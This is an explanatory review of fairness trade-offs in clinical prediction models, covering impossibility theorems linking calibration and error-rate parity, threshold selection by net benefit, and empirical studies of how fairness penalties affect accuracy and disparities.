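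The general rule takes two lines to derive. In a group of N patients with base rate p, the test flags N × p × TPR people who are ill and N × (1 − p) × FPR who are well, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Among flagged patients, the ratio of well to ill is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Equating the two ratios, and writing 1 − FNR for the true positive rate, gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, published:

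FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates must be proportional to p/(1 − p), the odds of being ill. In the invented model of 200 patients, the PPV at a 10% threshold is 30% in both groups. The odds are 1/4 in group A and 1/9 in group B, a ratio of 2.25. The true positive rate is also 1.5 times as high in A, so A's false positive rate is 2.25 × 1.5, or about 3.4, times B's.

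Chouldechova was trying to settle an argument about COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a criminal defendant's chance of reoffending. ProPublica had shown in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk label meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. In the Florida records that both sides used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Both sides had their facts right, because with those base rates, a label with the same PPV in both groups must have unequal error rates.

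The identity allows one exception. If every flagged patient is ill, the PPV is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, regardless of their base rates, so their false negative rates can also be equal. Few risk models come close to flagging only patients who are ill.

Predictive parity, which requires equal PPVs, differs from calibration. If group B had 15 flagged patients with a 20% risk and five with a 40% risk, instead of ten of each, its scores could still be perfectly calibrated, but its PPV would drop from 30% to 25%. When scores are calibrated, PPV is the average risk of everyone above the threshold, so it depends on how far above the threshold those risks are.

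### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores rather than yes-or-no labels. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome have the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have the outcome have the same average score in each group.

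Threshold-free equalized odds implies the two conditions on averages, because identical distributions have identical means. By the theorem, all three conditions can hold together only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof is short. In a calibrated group the average score over all patients equals the base rate p. Let y be the average score of those who fall ill and x the average of those who stay well. Then

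(1 − p) × x + p × y = p, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p).

If x and y are the same in two groups, the left side of the equation is also the same, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1. In the invented model, the average score in group A is 30.5% for future patients and 17.4% for people who stay well. In group B, the averages are 22% and 8.7%. Both pairs satisfy the equation, and no calibrated model could make the two pairs equal without predicting perfectly.

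Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but a model that meets them may not be useful. For example, giving every patient a score equal to the base rate meets all three but doesn't help a doctor distinguish between patients. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. These results don't depend on how the scores are produced, so they apply to a doctor's estimates as much as to an algorithm's.

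The theorem is about average scores, so a well-calibrated model can still have equal sensitivity and specificity at a single threshold across groups whose outcome rates differ. Paulus and Kent write that this is impossible, but their own example shows otherwise. Suppose a model gives every patient in the 20% group a score of either 50% or 6%, and every patient in the 30% group a score of either 63% or 10%, in line with the table. Those scores are calibrated, and at a threshold of 30% both groups have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, cite a 2020 paper by Reich and Vijaykumar that makes the two criteria compatible in much this way. But the error rates would no longer match at a threshold of 55%, and even at 30% a positive result would mean a 50% risk in one group and 63% in the other. With real data, a calibrated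 model would meet equalized odds at a guideline's threshold only by coincidence or by design.

### Why ordinary training favours calibration

Training a model without fairness constraints usually produces approximate calibration within each group. Suppose that among patients given a risk score of 10%, 10% of group A and 15% of group B fall ill. Raising the scores of these group B patients to 15% would lower the prediction loss, so training will make that change if the model can distinguish them from the group A patients.

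Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, bound the gap between scores and observed risk using a model's excess loss. This is the difference between its average loss and that of the best possible predictor, which knows the true risk given all the recorded features and the patient's group. With squared error as the loss, the average gap between a patient's score and the observed risk in their group is at most four times the square root of the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.0001 therefore limits the gap to 4 percentage points. For one group taken alone, the bound is twice the square root of the excess loss divided by the group's share of the population. If the group makes up 1% of patients, the same excess loss allows a gap of 20 points, so the guarantee is weak for small groups.

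The excess is small when the model is flexible enough, the training data are plentiful and the features more or less reveal the group. The last condition can easily fail in medicine. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used a national survey of 18,000 American adults to predict diabetes from age and body mass index. Among Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1.15%, close to 2% had diabetes, while the model overestimated the risk of white patients. These systematic errors disappeared when the researchers added race and ethnicity to the model.

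Liu and colleagues used records of 48,842 adults to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The scores were close to calibrated by race and gender, and only slightly less so when the model did not use the group as an input. None of their experiments used clinical data, but *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) provides some clinical support. It reports that an unconstrained model predicting oedema, a build-up of fluid, had an average calibration error of one percentage point in one sex and two in the other.

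Error rates behave differently. As Liu and colleagues added training examples, the prediction loss fell and so did the differences in calibration between groups, but the differences in average score between people with the same outcome did not. They proved that even the best possible predictor has a floor under this second kind of gap:

(share of the variation in outcomes that the data cannot explain) × (average distance between a group's base rate and the overall base rate)

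If the invented model's three scores were the best anyone could do, 85% of the variation in who falls ill would remain unexplained. Each group's base rate is 5 points from the overall rate of 15%, so the floor is 85% of 5 points, or about 4.3 points, and the model is exactly at that floor. A new measurement that predicted the disease better would lower the floor, but data from more patients of the same kind would not.

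Elzayn and Goldin extended the arithmetic to models that are miscalibrated in some groups, which is where a penalty tends to lead. Their identity holds for two groups and any score that is calibrated over the whole population:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (A's share of the ill − A's share of the well)

Imbalance is a weighted average of the differences between the groups' mean scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is a weighted average of the differences in observed risk among people with the same score. In the invented model, the mean squared error is 0.109, and group A accounts for 67% of those who fall ill and 47% of those who stay well, so the right side is 0.021. Because the scores are calibrated, all of it is imbalance. A penalty can convert some of the imbalance into miscalibration, but the total grows if the penalty also makes predictions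 less accurate.

Elzayn and Goldin trained models on the Florida defendants with increasing penalties on the gap in scores among reoffenders. The imbalance fell, but the miscalibration rose and their sum went up. Only more accurate predictions shrink the sum, which is a reason to improve the data before adding a penalty. The identity has a weakness as a measure of unfairness because it adds signed differences, so a gap that favours one group among the ill can cancel a gap that favours the other among the well.

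### How the spread of risk changes error rates

Two groups can have equal base rates and perfectly calibrated scores but very different error rates. Take two groups of 200 patients, with 40 in each who will fall ill. In the first group, nothing in the records distinguishes the patients, so everyone's estimated risk is 20%. In the second, the records distinguish 100 patients with a risk of 5% from 100 with a risk of 35%. If clinicians treat patients whose estimated risk is above 10%, they treat everyone in the first group, so its true and false positive rates are both 100%. In the second group they treat only the 100 higher-risk patients, who include 35 of the 40 who will fall ill (87.5%) and 65 of the 160 who will not (41%).

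Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality, a term from economics. Whether clinicians apply the same standard to everyone depends on how they treat patients at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold. Error rates also depend on patients far from the threshold, so they change with the shape of the whole risk distribution. Most risks lie near 0 or 1 when the available features predict the outcome well, and near the group's base rate when they predict it badly. A higher false positive rate in one group may therefore mean that the group faces a lower threshold, has a higher base rate, or has records that are more or less informative than those of other groups.

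An error rate can also easily change without affecting anyone's care. In the invented model, group A has a false positive rate of 52.5%. Suppose the clinic enrols 100 more people in group A who have a 1% risk and so don't get the drug. The false positive rate drops to about 23% because the group now has many more people who stay well, but every original patient gets the same treatment as before.

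Corbett-Davies and Goel tested what it would take to equalize false positive rates among the Florida defendants. Police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences, and the researchers' risk estimates were about equally good at ranking people in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white ones. They supposed that the right threshold for detention was a 25% risk. The least costly way to equalize false positive rates was to set thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper attaches the figures to the opposite groups, but this must be a slip, since its conclusion is that white defendants would face too strict a threshold.)

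They then kept the 25% threshold but deliberately blurred the scores of Black defendants, merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all their average score. The false positive rates became equal once the AUROC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. This undercuts the argument by Hardt and colleagues that equalized odds rewards a developer for collecting better data on a badly predicted group, because a developer who cares only about the false positive rate could sometimes do better by discarding data. The objection is weaker against the full criterion, because blurring the scores also lowers the true positive rate, which equalized odds constrains too.

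### Which threshold does the most good?

The case against equalizing error rates rests on more than incompatible definitions. It also depends on a theory of how to choose a threshold.

Treating someone who has the disease, or will develop it, brings some benefit compared with leaving them untreated. Treating someone who doesn't have it brings some harm. For a patient with risk r, treatment is worth

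r × benefit − (1 − r) × harm

on average. This is negative at low risks and positive at high ones, and it is zero when r equals harm/(harm + benefit). That is the best threshold. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, give the example of a 5% threshold, which is right when the benefit is 19 times the harm. They also quote figures for colorectal cancer from earlier work. Missing a cancer scores −100, finding one scores −11, investigating a healthy person scores −1 because of the risk of bleeding or a perforated bowel, and leaving a healthy person alone scores 0. The benefit is then 89 and the harm 1, which gives a threshold of 1/90, or about 1.1%.

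Running the calculation backwards means that anyone who picks a threshold has implicitly stated how they weigh benefit against harm. Net benefit uses this to put true and false positives on the same scale. For a threshold t and base rate p it is

net benefit = p × TPR − (1 − p) × FPR × t/(1 − t)

and its unit is one true positive per patient. At t = 10% the weight on false positives is 1/9, so according to *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), a clinician who uses this threshold accepts nine false positives for each true positive.

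The best threshold depends only on the harm and benefit of treatment. Group A's higher base rate is already reflected in its patients' scores, since more of them have scores of 20% or 40%, so adjusting the threshold for it would count it twice. If the scores are calibrated in each group and the harms and benefits of treatment are the same, the same threshold does the most good in every group.

If 10% is the right threshold for the preventive drug, the invented model shows the loss from departing from it. The last row of the table gives the best equalized-odds rule for these patients, which is the partly random rule from the previous section.

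| Policy | Net benefit, group A | Net benefit, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 0.111 | 0 |
| 10% threshold for both groups | 0.133 | 0.044 |
| Equal opportunity: 30% threshold for A, 10% for B | 0.100 | 0.044 |
| Equalized odds, with random selection | 0.107 | 0.038 |

Both groups do worse under equalized odds than with a single threshold. Group A would do better than under equalized odds if clinicians ignored the model and gave everyone the drug. The loss from equalized odds is equivalent to about 26 true positives per 1,000 patients in group A and about seven per 1,000 in group B.

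Net benefit can't exceed the base rate, so its maximum is 0.20 for group A and 0.10 for group B. The numbers are therefore not comparable between columns, and a lower figure for B does not by itself mean that the model works badly for B. The useful comparison is between policies within the same group.

### Three ways to reach equal error rates

Pfohl and colleagues argued in 2022 that a fairness constraint typically reduces utility through some combination of shifted thresholds, distorted scores and a worse fit. The diabetes example shows how these three effects differ.

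Shifting thresholds is the most visible way to equalize error rates. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues took 1.5% as the risk at which screening for diabetes becomes worthwhile. If that threshold applied to everyone and the risk scores accounted for race and ethnicity, screening would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients with it. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would give both groups a false negative rate of 0.7%. But white patients with a risk between 0.9% and 1.5% would then be screened even though they could expect more harm than good from it, and Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% would not be screened even though they could expect to benefit.

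The harm to any one of these patients is small. Treating or testing a patient with risk r is worth (r − t)/(1 − t) true positives, which is close to zero when r is near the threshold t. An Asian patient with a 2.5% risk who is no longer tested loses about a hundredth of the value of detecting one case. The total harm depends on how many people lie between the old and new thresholds and how far apart the thresholds are, so it is small for a slight adjustment but can be very large for a big one.

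If a model's scores are distorted, a single threshold can produce the same decisions as separate thresholds for each group. Suppose a fairness penalty pushed the scores together until a white patient with a 0.9% risk and an Asian patient with a 2.5% risk both scored 1.5%. Clinicians using a 1.5% threshold would appear to treat everyone alike, but the implied thresholds, the observed risks of patients who score exactly 1.5%, would be 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Distorted scores are harder to notice than separate thresholds, and they misinform any doctor or patient who reads the score as a probability.

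*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) contains a formula that isolates the effect of the distortion. It splits net benefit into

(share treated)/(1 − t) × (their average score − t) + (share treated)/(1 − t) × (their observed risk − their average score)

The second part is zero when the scores of treated patients are accurate on average. It is negative when the scores overstate their risk, as they would for the white patients just above the threshold in this example.

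The distortion is reversible as long as the scores still rank patients correctly within each group. Pfohl and colleagues note that the best threshold on a miscalibrated score is the score at which observed risk equals the intended risk threshold. A hospital could find that score for each group and make the same decisions it would have made with an undistorted model. The gap in error rates would then return, which would defeat the purpose of the penalty.

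If training has made the scores less informative, as with the blurred scores that had an AUROC of 0.57, no threshold or recalibration can recover the lost information. In the extreme case, a model that gives every patient the same label closes every gap in error rates, and *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* warns that extreme thresholds can produce this result.

Separate thresholds for each group at least leave the risk scores unchanged, so a doctor can see what each group loses. Developers who use a training penalty have to measure calibration and AUROC in each group afterwards to find out how much it has distorted the scores and worsened the model's fit.

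The 2023 journal version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues) goes further and concludes that formal fairness criteria typically lead to "strongly Pareto dominated" policies, meaning that some other policy would be better by every standard the decision-makers care about. The invented model is an example if only the net benefit to each group matters, but it may not be if people also value equal error rates for their own sake.

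### What the argument assumes

The argument for a single threshold depends on several assumptions, some of which Pfohl and colleagues state. The records must capture the outcome equally well in every group. If doctors miss more heart attacks in women, a model can appear calibrated for women and still underestimate their risk. Patients with the same risk must also get the same benefit and harm from treatment, whichever group they belong to. Finally, clinicians must be able to treat everyone above the threshold, which they cannot do when the treatment is a scarce organ or intensive care bed.

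Paulus and Kent add that the patient and the doctor must want the same thing from the prediction. Someone deciding whether to take a statin has no reason to want a risk estimate that is too high or too low, but someone hoping for a place on a rationed programme may have a reason to want an inaccurate one.

Calibration is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates default risk from an applicant's neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants in the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated by race, and the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. A medical model that left out an informative test would have the same flaw. A single threshold is best only for the scores the hospital has, and with better scores it might recommend treatment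 for quite different people.

Finally, the theory treats the thresholded risk score as the decision, although in a clinic it is usually advice. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, argue that the clinician's final decision is what matters morally, and that it may be unfair even if the model is fair, and vice versa. They cite an online experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's risk assessments deviated from them more harshly for Black defendants than for white ones. Grote and Keeling knew of no similar study in health care but thought it plausible that doctors would do the same.

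## What does the penalty cost in accuracy, and how much disparity does it remove?

The arithmetic above implies that a model pushed towards equalized odds will usually predict less well, but it doesn't give the size of the loss. In experiments on patient records, the loss has ranged from a large fall in AUROC to no measurable change. Most of the studies that found a small loss either removed little of the disparity or used an accuracy measure that would barely change even if predictions got worse.

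### Accuracy lost, overall and group by group

The first clinical test used the 250,509 Stanford patients described earlier, 3,388 of whom had a cardiovascular event during follow-up. Pfohl and colleagues trained one unconstrained model and three others, each against an adversary trained to predict the patient's race, gender or age group from the score. They tested the models on a tenth of the patients, about 25,000 people, of whom about 340 had an event. The unconstrained model had an AUROC of 0.773. Training against the adversary lowered it to 0.742 for race, 0.743 for gender and 0.694 for age.

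| Group | Share with an event | AUROC, unconstrained | AUROC, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1.4% | 0.726 | 0.704 |
| Black | 2.7% | 0.785 | 0.740 |
| Hispanic | 1.5% | 0.721 | 0.724 |
| Other race | 1.3% | 0.783 | 0.792 |
| Unknown race | 0.5% | 0.824 | 0.770 |
| White | 1.4% | 0.768 | 0.744 |
| Female | 1.2% | 0.768 | 0.749 |
| Male | 1.7% | 0.769 | 0.731 |
| Aged 40–55 | 0.6% | 0.726 | 0.689 |
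| Aged 55–65 | 1.3% | 0.741 | 0.742 |
| Aged 65–75 | 2.0% | 0.699 | 0.672 |
| Aged 75 or over | 4.0% | 0.679 | 0.662 |

AUROC fell in nine of the twelve groups. The other three gained less than 0.01 each, which could easily be chance in groups with roughly 25 to 80 events in the test data. AUROC fell by 0.045 for Black patients, although they had the highest event rate of any racial group and so had much to gain from accurate prediction. That figure is also uncertain, because it depends on about 24 events. Pfohl and colleagues had reasoned that gains for groups the unconstrained model served badly might offset losses elsewhere, but they concluded that any such benefit was smaller than the loss in most groups.

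The equalized odds penalty for age lowered overall AUROC by 0.079, but by no more than 0.037 within any age group. Overall AUROC also compares patients of different ages. The unconstrained model ranks many of these pairs correctly by giving older people higher scores, since events were more than six times as common at 75 and over as between 40 and 55. Equalized odds removes much of that advantage. The overall loss still matters to a doctor who applies one threshold to patients of all ages.

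In their 2020 study, Pfohl and colleagues looked for patterns that hold across many models. They used records from 198,644 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals, 8.1 million patients in an American insurance database, and 26,170 intensive-care patients in Boston. The study covered 25 combinations of a predicted outcome and a patient attribute (race or ethnicity, sex, or age). Nine came from Stanford, where the outcomes were death in hospital, a stay of a week or more, and readmission within 30 days of discharge. Twelve came from Boston, which had four outcomes, and four came from the insurance database, which had no data on race.

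The unconstrained readmission model at Stanford ranked patients much better in some groups than in others. Its AUROC was 0.80 for patients of "other" race, 0.78 for Asian patients, 0.77 for Hispanic patients, 0.71 for white patients and 0.66 for Black patients. With few exceptions across the 25 combinations, each increase in λ on the equalized-odds or equal-opportunity penalty reduced performance in every group, including those where it was already lowest. "You might actually make the algorithm worse for everybody," said Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of medicine who co-wrote the study, in an interview for Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* (2020).

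The readmission model did improve for Black patients under a penalty for violating demographic parity rather than equalized odds. At λ = 3.6, its AUROC for them rose from 0.66 to 0.69. Its average precision, which is higher when more of the top-scoring patients have the outcome, rose from 0.15 to 0.17. This is odd because demographic parity ignores the outcome. It is also weak evidence, since the test data contained only about 45 readmissions of Black patients and the gain comes from one of ten penalty weights.

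### How much of the gap closed

In the heart-disease study, the adversary brought the groups' scores closer together. Among patients who stayed well, the average distance between the score distributions of two racial groups fell from 0.9 percentage points to 0.1. Among patients who had an event, it fell from 2.6 points to 0.9. The results for error rates at the 7.5% threshold were less clear-cut. Pfohl and colleagues measured the spread of these rates across groups with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the groups' rates divided by their mean.

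| Spread between groups at a 7.5% threshold | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, unconstrained | 0.267 | 0.118 | 0.347 |
| False negative rate, with adversary | 0.044 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| False positive rate, unconstrained | 0.451 | 0.477 | 0.927 |
| False positive rate, with adversary | 0.563 | 0.231 | 0.522 |

The adversary greatly reduced the spread of false negative rates. Contrary to the paper's text, it did not do the same for false positive rates, whose spread between racial groups rose by a quarter.

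The coefficient can also mislead, whether it falls or rises. If a model misses 60% of cases in one group and 80% in another, the mean is 70%, the standard deviation is 10 points, and the coefficient is 0.14. If it instead misses 94% and 98%, the coefficient drops to 0.02, but the model is nearly useless to both groups. Something like this may have happened here, because only 1.35% of patients had an event, and an adversary that draws scores towards the average would leave few people above 7.5%. False positive rates would then be very small, and a small difference between two very small rates can produce a large coefficient, so the rise in their spread need not mean that the gap widened. The paper's tables give the spreads but not the rates, so neither explanation is certain.

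Pfohl and colleagues traced much of the difficulty with race to the 30,300 patients whose race was unknown. In the unconstrained model, the other five groups already had similar score distributions, while the unknown group, with an event rate of 0.5%, had a different one. Adversarial training moved the unknown group's distribution towards the others but made the other five less similar to one another. So a category that reflects record-keeping more than any shared feature of the patients drove a large part of the adjustment.

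In the 2020 study, a penalty typically reduced the violation it targeted. The readmission model was an exception when sex was the attribute. The strongest equal-opportunity penalty raised the distance between the sexes' scores among readmitted patients from 0.0056 to 0.0069. The distance was already tiny, which left little to remove. Training also compared the logarithms of the scores using the MMD, whereas Pfohl and colleagues reported the earth mover's distance between the scores themselves, and a penalty can shrink the first while the second grows.

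Some gaps closed because the model got worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients. When age was the attribute in the readmission model, the equal-opportunity penalty at λ = 10 cut the violation of demographic parity from 0.041 to 0.001, although it wasn't designed to target demographic parity. AUROC also fell sharply in every age group. A model that gives almost everyone the same score would produce this pattern.

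### Calibration

The two Stanford studies seem to disagree about calibration. The heart-disease study found no trade-off. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the risk score and the outcome, was 0.0143 for the unconstrained model and between 0.0136 and 0.0138 for the other three. Lower is better, and Pfohl and colleagues took this as a sign of better calibration. In the 2020 study, calibration within groups generally got worse as λ rose on either the equalized-odds or the equal-opportunity penalty.

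The second finding is more reliable. The Brier score depends on calibration and on how well a model separates patients, but when the outcome is rare, better separation barely improves it. Assigning every patient the cohort's average risk of 1.35% would give a Brier score of about 0.0133 if events were equally common in the test data, so none of the four trained models clearly beat a constant prediction. Moving predicted risks towards the average can therefore improve the Brier score without making the predictions more useful. For Black patients, however, the Brier score worsened from 0.0294 to 0.0307.

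The baselines also differed. In the heart-disease study, Pfohl and colleagues stopped training when AUROC, which does not measure calibration, peaked on validation patients. In the 2020 study they tuned the unconstrained models on cross-entropy, which penalizes miscalibration, so those models started out better calibrated, which left more room for the penalty to worsen calibration. The unconstrained readmission model, for instance, overestimated risk by an average of 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points in each racial group, where readmission rates were between 4% and 6%.

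In the model of hospital deaths, when age was the attribute, every type of penalty caused a similar amount of relative miscalibration, meaning that the same score corresponded to different observed risks in different groups. Most of this miscalibration was in a few age groups.

### Studies that found small costs

Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, reported a much smaller loss of accuracy. They trained a neural network to detect COVID-19 in emergency patients from blood tests and vital signs, with an adversary that tried to predict each patient's ethnicity. The training data covered 114,957 Oxford patients from before the pandemic and 701 with confirmed infections. They tested the network on 72,223 patients at four British hospital trusts, with a threshold chosen to catch 90% of infections.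 Compared with a network trained without the adversary, AUROC rose by 0.001 in Oxford, stayed the same in Bedfordshire, and fell by 0.003 in Birmingham and 0.010 in Portsmouth.

Outside Oxford, the network that Yang and colleagues trained adversarially lost little accuracy but also did little to reduce differences between ethnic groups in missed infections. The standard deviation of true positive rates across the groups fell from 3.9 percentage points to 2.2 in Oxford, but by only 0.1 points at each of the other three trusts, for example from 9.6 to 9.5 in Bedfordshire. The spread of false positive rates narrowed by 1.2 points in Birmingham, by less than a point in Oxford and Bedfordshire, and not at all in Portsmouth. Yang and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had demonstrably improved equalized odds with minimal loss.

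A second paper from the same group, *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning* (Yang, Soltan and colleagues, 2023), compared the ordinary and adversarial networks with a reinforcement learning model, which learns from rewards for correct answers. The researchers designed the rewards to counter bias. All the models again used thresholds set for a sensitivity of 90%.

| Trust and model | Spread of true positive rates | Spread of false positive rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
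|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, ordinary | 0.066 | 0.028 | 89.0% | 63.1% | 0.875 |
| Portsmouth, adversarial | 0.050 | 0.014 | 87.9% | 59.5% | 0.865 |
| Portsmouth, reinforcement | 0.047 | 0.037 | 87.6% | 51.2% | 0.834 |
| Birmingham, ordinary | 0.069 | 0.052 | 87.3% | 66.7% | 0.868 |
| Birmingham, adversarial | 0.072 | 0.039 | 86.7% | 63.7% | 0.865 |
| Birmingham, reinforcement | 0.057 | 0.041 | 87.9% | 57.4% | 0.849 |
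| Bedfordshire, ordinary | 0.059 | 0.039 | 87.0% | 80.3% | 0.912 |
| Bedfordshire, adversarial | below 0.001 | 0.045 | 87.7% | 77.9% | 0.912 |
| Bedfordshire, reinforcement | 0.030 | 0.010 | 93.5% | 69.1% | 0.923 |

AUROC hides most of the lost accuracy here. For every 1,000 uninfected patients, the adversarial network raised 24 to 36 more false alarms than the ordinary network, and the reinforcement-learning model raised 93 to 119 more. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement-learning model had the lowest or second-lowest specificity. In Portsmouth and Birmingham, the adversarial network also missed slightly more infections than the ordinary one. More false alarms may be acceptable in a test meant to rule out infection quickly, but a hospital that has to isolate everyone who tests positive would isolate about 100 more uninfected patients per 1,000 with the reinforcement-learning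 model.

The second paper also covers a different task, predicting whether patients would be discharged from intensive care, on which the adversary seems to have helped. The adversarial network had an AUROC of 0.861, compared with 0.847 for the ordinary network, and a higher specificity. But the margins of error overlap, and the spread of true positive rates was slightly larger with the adversary. An ordinary model built from decision trees did better than both, with an AUROC of 0.875.

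Some of the gaps in these tables depend on very few patients. The Bedfordshire group in the first paper had 1,177 patients, 36 of them Black. At the trust's overall infection rate, about four of those 36 would be infected, so one missed infection would change the group's true positive rate by about 25 points. As *KAISEN* points out, the true-positive part of an equalized-odds gap depends on the number of positive cases in the smaller group, not the group's total size. The spread of "below 0.001" in the table is therefore little reassurance that the gap is precise.

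In *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer*, Carbunaru, Neshatvar and colleagues (2024) predicted who would die within five years, using the records of 16,481 Americans who had their bladders removed. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity. They measured fairness with an equalized odds ratio across eight groups defined by sex and race, where 1 means equal error rates. Their best unconstrained model had an F1 score of 0.860 and a ratio of 0.619.

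Carbunaru and colleagues tried three remedies. Removing correlations between the inputs and the patients' sex and race raised the ratio to 0.750 and left F1 at 0.861. Constrained training, using the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues described earlier, raised the ratio to 0.667 with the same F1. Separate thresholds for each group raised the ratio to 0.750 but reduced F1 to 0.847. Carbunaru and colleagues concluded that the effect on accuracy was negligible, and they put the model with the correlations removed online.

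But 75% of these patients died within five years. A rule that predicted death for everyone would have had an F1 score of about 0.854, just below the trained models, and a perfect equalized odds ratio of 1. The unconstrained model was close to that rule, since it wrongly predicted death for 83% of survivors. So the remedies could barely have lowered F1.

The ratio is also fragile. The study had 48 Asian women, 14 of whom survived, so the test data probably held about three survivors. Ratios of exactly 0.667 and 0.750 would result if the model misclassified two of three survivors, or three of four, in the best-off group and all the survivors in another. If so, the reported gain in fairness could depend on the predictions for one or two people.

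### Similar accuracy, different patients flagged

The opioid study is large enough to avoid that problem. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) used 366,825 episodes of outpatient medication treatment for opioid addiction in the United States between 2015 and 2019. Its models predicted whether a patient would drop out early, which happened in 54% of episodes, and whether treatment would last more than 180 days, which happened in 39%. A clinic could use the first prediction to decide who gets reminders, counselling or a peer coach.

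The most accurate model, an ensemble of decision trees, had an AUROC of only 0.689 for predicting dropout. Among patients who did not drop out, it wrongly flagged 57% of Black patients and 30% of white patients. Wang and colleagues tried three remedies: giving more weight in training to under-represented combinations of race and outcome, constrained training, and separate thresholds. Each cut the larger of the two error-rate gaps from 27 percentage points to below 5 and changed overall accuracy by no more than a percentage point.

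The table converts their error rates into patients, using the dropout rates in the data (53% for white patients and 60% for Black patients).

| Per 1,000 patients of each race | White, rightly flagged | White, wrongly flagged | Black, rightly flagged | Black, wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 295 | 141 | 473 | 227 | 62.6% |
| Reweighted training data | 316 | 158 | 364 | 147 | 62.5% |
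| Constrained training | 397 | 234 | 459 | 216 | 63.4% |
| Separate thresholds | 330 | 174 | 371 | 153 | 62.4% |

Constrained training closed the gap mainly by flagging more white patients. For every 1,000 white patients, it correctly flagged 102 more who would drop out and wrongly flagged 93 more who would not, so accuracy barely changed. Reweighting closed the gap mainly by flagging fewer Black patients, and for every 1,000 it missed 109 whom the unconstrained model would have caught. If a flag brings a phone call and a peer coach, those 109 patients lose that support, while few Black patients lose it under constrained training. The comparison would be rather different if a flag brought unwelcome monitoring. A clinic with staff to follow up 450 of every 1,000 patients could not use the constrained model as it stands, because the model flags about 630 of every 1,000 white patients and 675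 of every 1,000 Black patients.

The same algorithm worked in the opposite direction on the other outcome, treatment lasting more than 180 days. Constrained training reduced the racial gap in true positive rates from 24 points to less than one, and accuracy fell from 65.9% to 65.7%. The true positive rate rose from 29% to 33% for white patients but fell from 53% to 33% for Black patients. Accuracy is again a crude measure, since a model that predicted that nobody would stay that long would be right 61% of the time.

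Leaving race out of the inputs narrowed the gap in false positive rates for dropping out from 27 points to 16, and AUROC fell by only 0.001. The rest of the gap remained because other inputs were proxies for race. As with the diabetes model in the previous section, however, leaving out race can make risk estimates wrong for particular groups.

### Why the costs differ

Part of the variation comes from the patients and the disease. The minimum gap in average scores described in the previous section is larger when base rates are further apart or the data explain less of the outcome, and shrinking the gap below that minimum worsens accuracy or calibration. In the heart-disease data, the event rate varied more than sixfold by age but by less than half between the sexes, and the loss of AUROC was more than twice as large for age. Blood tests that detect a current infection leave less of the outcome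 unexplained than health records used to predict a future heart attack, which may be one reason the COVID-19 networks lost so little accuracy.

The size of the starting gap also matters, and it can change over time. When Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis on episodes from 2020 to 2023, the unconstrained model's racial gap for dropping out had fallen from 27 points to 15, and its AUROC had risen from 0.689 to 0.738. A clinic that adopted a remedy based on the older data would have given up accuracy to close a gap that had already nearly halved.

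Researchers' choices explain much of the rest. In the heart-disease study, Pfohl and colleagues prioritized the alignment of scores when choosing among their models, which almost guarantees a large loss of accuracy. Choosing the most accurate model that halved the gap would have produced a smaller loss. The 2020 study avoided this choice by reporting results for all ten penalty weights, but no hospital would sensibly use the largest ones. The near-universal decline it found is good evidence that the penalty reduces accuracy, but weaker evidence of how much a modest penalty would reduce it.

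The studies also used different versions of the criterion. Both Stanford studies aimed for the threshold-free version, which constrains scores at every threshold. In the bladder cancer and opioid studies, the remedies that equalized error rates did so at only one threshold, which is easier and lets the model rank patients as well as it can elsewhere. Such a remedy can appear to lose little accuracy, but that may no longer hold if a guideline changes the threshold.

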